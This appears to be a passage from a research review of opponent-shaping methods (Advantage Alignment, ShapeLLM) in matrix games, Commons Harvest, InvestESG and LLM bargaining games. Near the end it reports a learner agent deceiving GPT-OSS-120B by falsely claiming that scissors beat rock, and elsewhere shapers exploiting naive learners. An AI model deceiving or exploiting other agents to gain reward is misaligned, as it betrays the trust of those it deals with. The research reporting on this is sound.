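Suppose a cooperator asks for 5 of the items it values most and nothing of the rest, a defector always asks for 5, and each agent is equally likely to have the higher value. On a scale where 1 is the most an item can be worth, the average payoffs are:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.25, 0.55 |
| **Defect** | 0.55, 0.25 | 0.30, 0.30 |

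The bottom-right score of 0.30 and the cooperator's 0.25 against a defector agree with the scores Duque and colleagues report. The game is a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating lowers a player's own score by 0.05 and raises the other player's by 0.25. As in the standard matrix, a shaper can influence the other player only when the game is repeated.

Ordinary PPO agents learned to ask for everything. PPO agents that Duque and colleagues trained on the sum of both rewards cooperated, but ordinary PPO agents exploited them. Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with copies of themselves and resisted exploitation by an agent that always defected. In a sample match, they started by defecting and gradually became more cooperative, whereas tit-for-tat would have cooperated from the start. Learning reciprocity through self-play therefore also works with continuous choices, though the dilemma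 is milder because the benefit of cooperation is five times the reward given up, instead of twice.

### More than two players

With more than two players, the correction in Advantage Alignment adds up the current advantages of everyone else. Player $i$ uses

$$A^{*,i}_t = A^i_t + \beta\gamma\Big(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A^i_k\Big)\sum_{j\neq i}A^j_t.$$

The sum in brackets doesn't show which players caused player $i$'s good or bad results, so if one of six neighbours takes too much, the correction makes player $i$ less inclined to help any of them. The policy can still learn to treat players differently if it can tell them apart. The problem doesn't arise in a two-player game, where the player who gets punished is always the one who caused the harm.

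Duque and colleagues tested the rule on Commons Harvest Open, in which seven agents pick apples from six bushes. Apples grow back only near other apples, so agents who pick a bush bare destroy it for everyone. Each agent sees a small window of pixels around itself. In the evaluation, five copies of the trained agent shared the environment with two exploiters.

The best Advantage Alignment agent averaged 1.63 on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the score of an exploiter trained for a billion steps. No other method in the comparison averaged more than 0.94. Duque and colleagues chose the best of 10 training runs, following contest rules, so 1.63 is not what a typical run would achieve. PPO agents trained on summed rewards did worse than ordinary PPO agents. Five copies of the Advantage Alignment agent could preserve the bushes despite the exploiters, but none of the agents was still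 learning.

*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* applies the rule to InvestESG, a simulation of climate investment over a hundred years. Companies decide how much capital to spend on reducing climate risk, and investors decide which companies to fund. By default there are five companies and three investors.

The researchers first had to turn the simulation into a social dilemma. At its default settings, even investors with an extreme preference for green companies hardly changed the outcome. A company gains part of the benefit of its own climate spending, and other companies gain the rest. If the spending has little effect on the climate, neither a selfish company nor society has a reason to pay for it. If it has a very large effect, even a selfish company will pay. The company's interests conflict with society's only between these extremes. The researchers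 made the spending 70 times as effective, which put the full simulation in that range.

Advantage Alignment agents ended with more total wealth than PPO agents, including those with green incentives. They reached the same climate risk while spending less on reducing it, because they spent when the risk was rising and shared the costs more evenly. PPO agents trained on summed rewards couldn't find good policies with more than two companies and two investors, but Advantage Alignment kept total wealth high with up to 10 agents.

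In the Advantage Alignment runs, all the companies also shared one set of weights and all the investors shared another, while the PPO agents learned separately because sharing made them perform worse. Sharing weights could help companies coordinate even without opponent shaping. And because every agent in a run used the same learning rule, the experiment didn't test who would gain if a shaper met naive learners in the same economy.

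The paper also suggests a reason for cooperation that didn't arise in the hand calculations for matrix games. Advantages should average zero, but early in training the critic often underestimates an improving policy, so past advantages tend to be positive. A positive average makes the correction reward moves that help other players, even when the agent has nothing particular to reciprocate. If this bias were large enough, the rule would match learning from summed rewards. As the critic improves, the bias fades and only the part of the correction that depends on past play remains. Some of the cooperation in self-play may therefore come from an inaccurate critic instead of reciprocity.

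### Language models in the four matrix games

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* tests language model agents on all four matrix games. Each agent is a copy of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, which reads a description of the game and answers with a single token for its move. Both agents were trained with PPO, which updated only a small set of added weights.

ShapeLLM adapts M-FOS to language models. A trial consists of five episodes of 20 rounds. The naive learner updates its weights after each episode, and its prompt contains only the previous round. The shaper updates only after the whole trial, and its prompt also contains a running count of past outcomes, such as how often both players cooperated. The shaper has no access to the learner's weights or policy. Its horizon is five learning steps, compared with 100 in the original M-FOS experiments.

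The table shows payoffs per round after training. In the modified prisoner's dilemma, the shaper alone gets 6 for mutual cooperation instead of 3.

| Game | Each of two naive learners | Shaper | Naive learner facing the shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
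| Modified prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 |

The pattern from the small-policy experiments appears again in every game, though the details differ. The shaper exploits the learner in the prisoner's dilemma, matching pennies and chicken, and both gain in stag hunt.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs are 4, 3, 1 and 0. The two scores imply that the learner cooperated in more than 99% of rounds and the shaper in about 3%. The learner would have earned at least 1 per round by always defecting. The agents started out cooperative, but the shaper soon cooperated less, held steady for a while to maintain the learner's cooperation, and then gradually cooperated even less. When the learner was less cooperative at the start, the shaper reduced its cooperation more slowly.

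A score of 0.99 in matching pennies means winning more than 99% of rounds, whereas M-FOS won about 60% in the matrix-game tournament. The learner's moves must therefore have become almost completely predictable. The researchers had lowered its learning rate to a tenth of the usual value because pairs of naive learners otherwise ended up with deterministic strategies. The lower rate may also have made the learner slower to correct a bias.

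In chicken, a pair of naive learners always ended with one going straight and the other swerving. Their total payoff was then 4, the highest possible, and the shaper only determined who got the larger share. The choice of move labels affected the naive learners' starting policies, and which learner won depended on those policies. In a control experiment without shaping, one learner received a count of past outcomes and won 80% of runs. With different letters for its opponent's moves, it lost every run. ShapeLLM won with the same unfavourable letters.

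The stag hunt is easier than the one in the first section, because a hare hunter gets only 1 when the other player also hunts hare. Stag is therefore the better choice if the other player hunts stag more than half the time, rather than more than three-quarters. Nine in ten naive pairs still settled on hare, but with a shaper, every run ended with both players hunting stag.

The modified prisoner's dilemma shows how the shaper's own payoffs affect its partner. When the shaper received 6 for mutual cooperation, it preferred cooperation and induced the learner to cooperate too. When it was instead rewarded with the sum of both payoffs, the learner defected while the shaper cooperated. Under summed payoffs, the shaper does better by cooperating even against a defector, so it has no reason to punish defection. With the bonus for mutual cooperation, the shaper still gains by defecting against a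 defector, so its cooperation is conditional.

These results give little evidence of how ShapeLLM would perform against an unfamiliar learner. The shaper appears to have trained with one learner throughout each run, while M-FOS met a new one at the start of every meta-episode. The trained pair then played 100 evaluation games with frozen weights. Separate shapers trained against learners with several different starting policies all succeeded, but no single shaper had to work against all of those learners. The experiments also used a single small model that couldn't negotiate or explain its moves.

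### Advantage Alignment with language models

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* starts from the opposite concern, that ordinary training makes language models too selfish. The researchers trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models in self-play on three games, with each agent pursuing its own reward. One was the iterated prisoner's dilemma, with its name and move labels disguised so that the models couldn't rely on having read about it. The other two were bargaining games with the same splitting rule as the Negotiation Game.

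In Split No-Comm, the agents divide hats, books and balls without communicating. In Trust-and-Split, they divide 10 coins after exchanging one message each. Each agent is privately dealt rock, paper or scissors, and the two hands determine which agent values each coin at 10 and which at 1. Each agent therefore relies on the other to report its hand honestly to find out who should take the coins.

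Every model ended up playing greedily in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models initially cooperated more than greedy players would, but training removed that tendency. In Trust-and-Split, the agents reported their hands truthfully but still asked for all the coins. Naive learners therefore still drift to defection when the policy is a model trained on human text instead of a handful of probabilities.

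The dilemma in Trust-and-Split is mild. Two agents who let the higher-value player take all 10 coins average 50 per round, and two who always ask for everything average 27.5. A greedy agent facing an honest cooperator would average 52.5, and the cooperator would average 25. Cooperating therefore lowers an agent's own average by 2.5 and raises the other agent's by 25.

| Game | Benefit to the other player per unit of cost |
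|---|---|
| Standard prisoner's dilemma | 2 |
| Coin Game, penalty 2 | at least 2 |
| Coin Game, penalty 3 | at least 3 |
| Prisoner's dilemma in the ShapeLLM experiments | 3 |
| Negotiation Game | 5 |
| Trust-and-Split | 10 |

The Coin Game figures are minimums because a coin that an agent leaves alone may also earn its owner a point. Against tit-for-tat, cooperation gives a higher return if the discount factor exceeds the inverse of this ratio. The threshold is 1/2 in the standard game but only 1/10 in Trust-and-Split, so a much weaker incentive from reciprocity is enough there. Naive learners still failed to learn reciprocity.

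The version of Advantage Alignment adapted to Qwen 2.5 7B replaces the learned critic with the average return of other games that share the same random events, and its agents play against saved earlier versions of themselves. In the prisoner's dilemma, where greedy agents earn 1 per round, Advantage Alignment agents averaged 2.96 in the main test. With copies of themselves in Trust-and-Split, they earned 41.6, compared with 27.5 for agents from ordinary training. In Split No-Comm, they earned 109.8, compared with 82.5 for ordinary defectors. These gains are mutual, as in self-play between shapers in the prisoner's dilemma.

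Against greedy agents in Trust-and-Split, the Advantage Alignment agents earned 26.2 and their opponents 30.0. A pair of greedy agents would have earned 27.5 each, so the loss was small. Cooperators trained on summed rewards did far worse, earning 17.5 to the greedy agents' 50.6. The Advantage Alignment agents also exploited unconditional cooperators, earning 134 to their 102.7 in Split No-Comm, whereas tit-for-tat would have cooperated with them. The agents therefore learned to reciprocate but also to exploit, and the averages from the small prisoner's dilemma could have hidden the exploitation.

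To test whether a learner could exploit these agents, the researchers froze one and trained a new agent against it with ordinary reinforcement learning. The learner came to cooperate in Trust-and-Split because that was its best reply. When they repeated the test with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B at low reasoning effort as the frozen opponent, the learner's reward rose while the model's fell. The learner sometimes claimed, for example, that scissors beat rock, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted the claim and asked for less. Like the Good Shepherd, the frozen Advantage Alignment agent gets a learner to cooperate by playing a policy to which cooperation is the best reply. It can't run the alternating strategy that M-FOS uses against naive learners.

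Training depended on each part of the method. Without the alignment term, all agents became greedy. Without saved opponents, agents in Split No-Comm earned only 82.7, and without the grouped averages, agents in Trust-and-Split earned 27.0. Two of the eight training runs still ended in greedy play. When the same settings were applied to another model, Olmo 3 7B, on Trust-and-Split, all three runs broke down after about 400 training steps and the model's answers became malformed.
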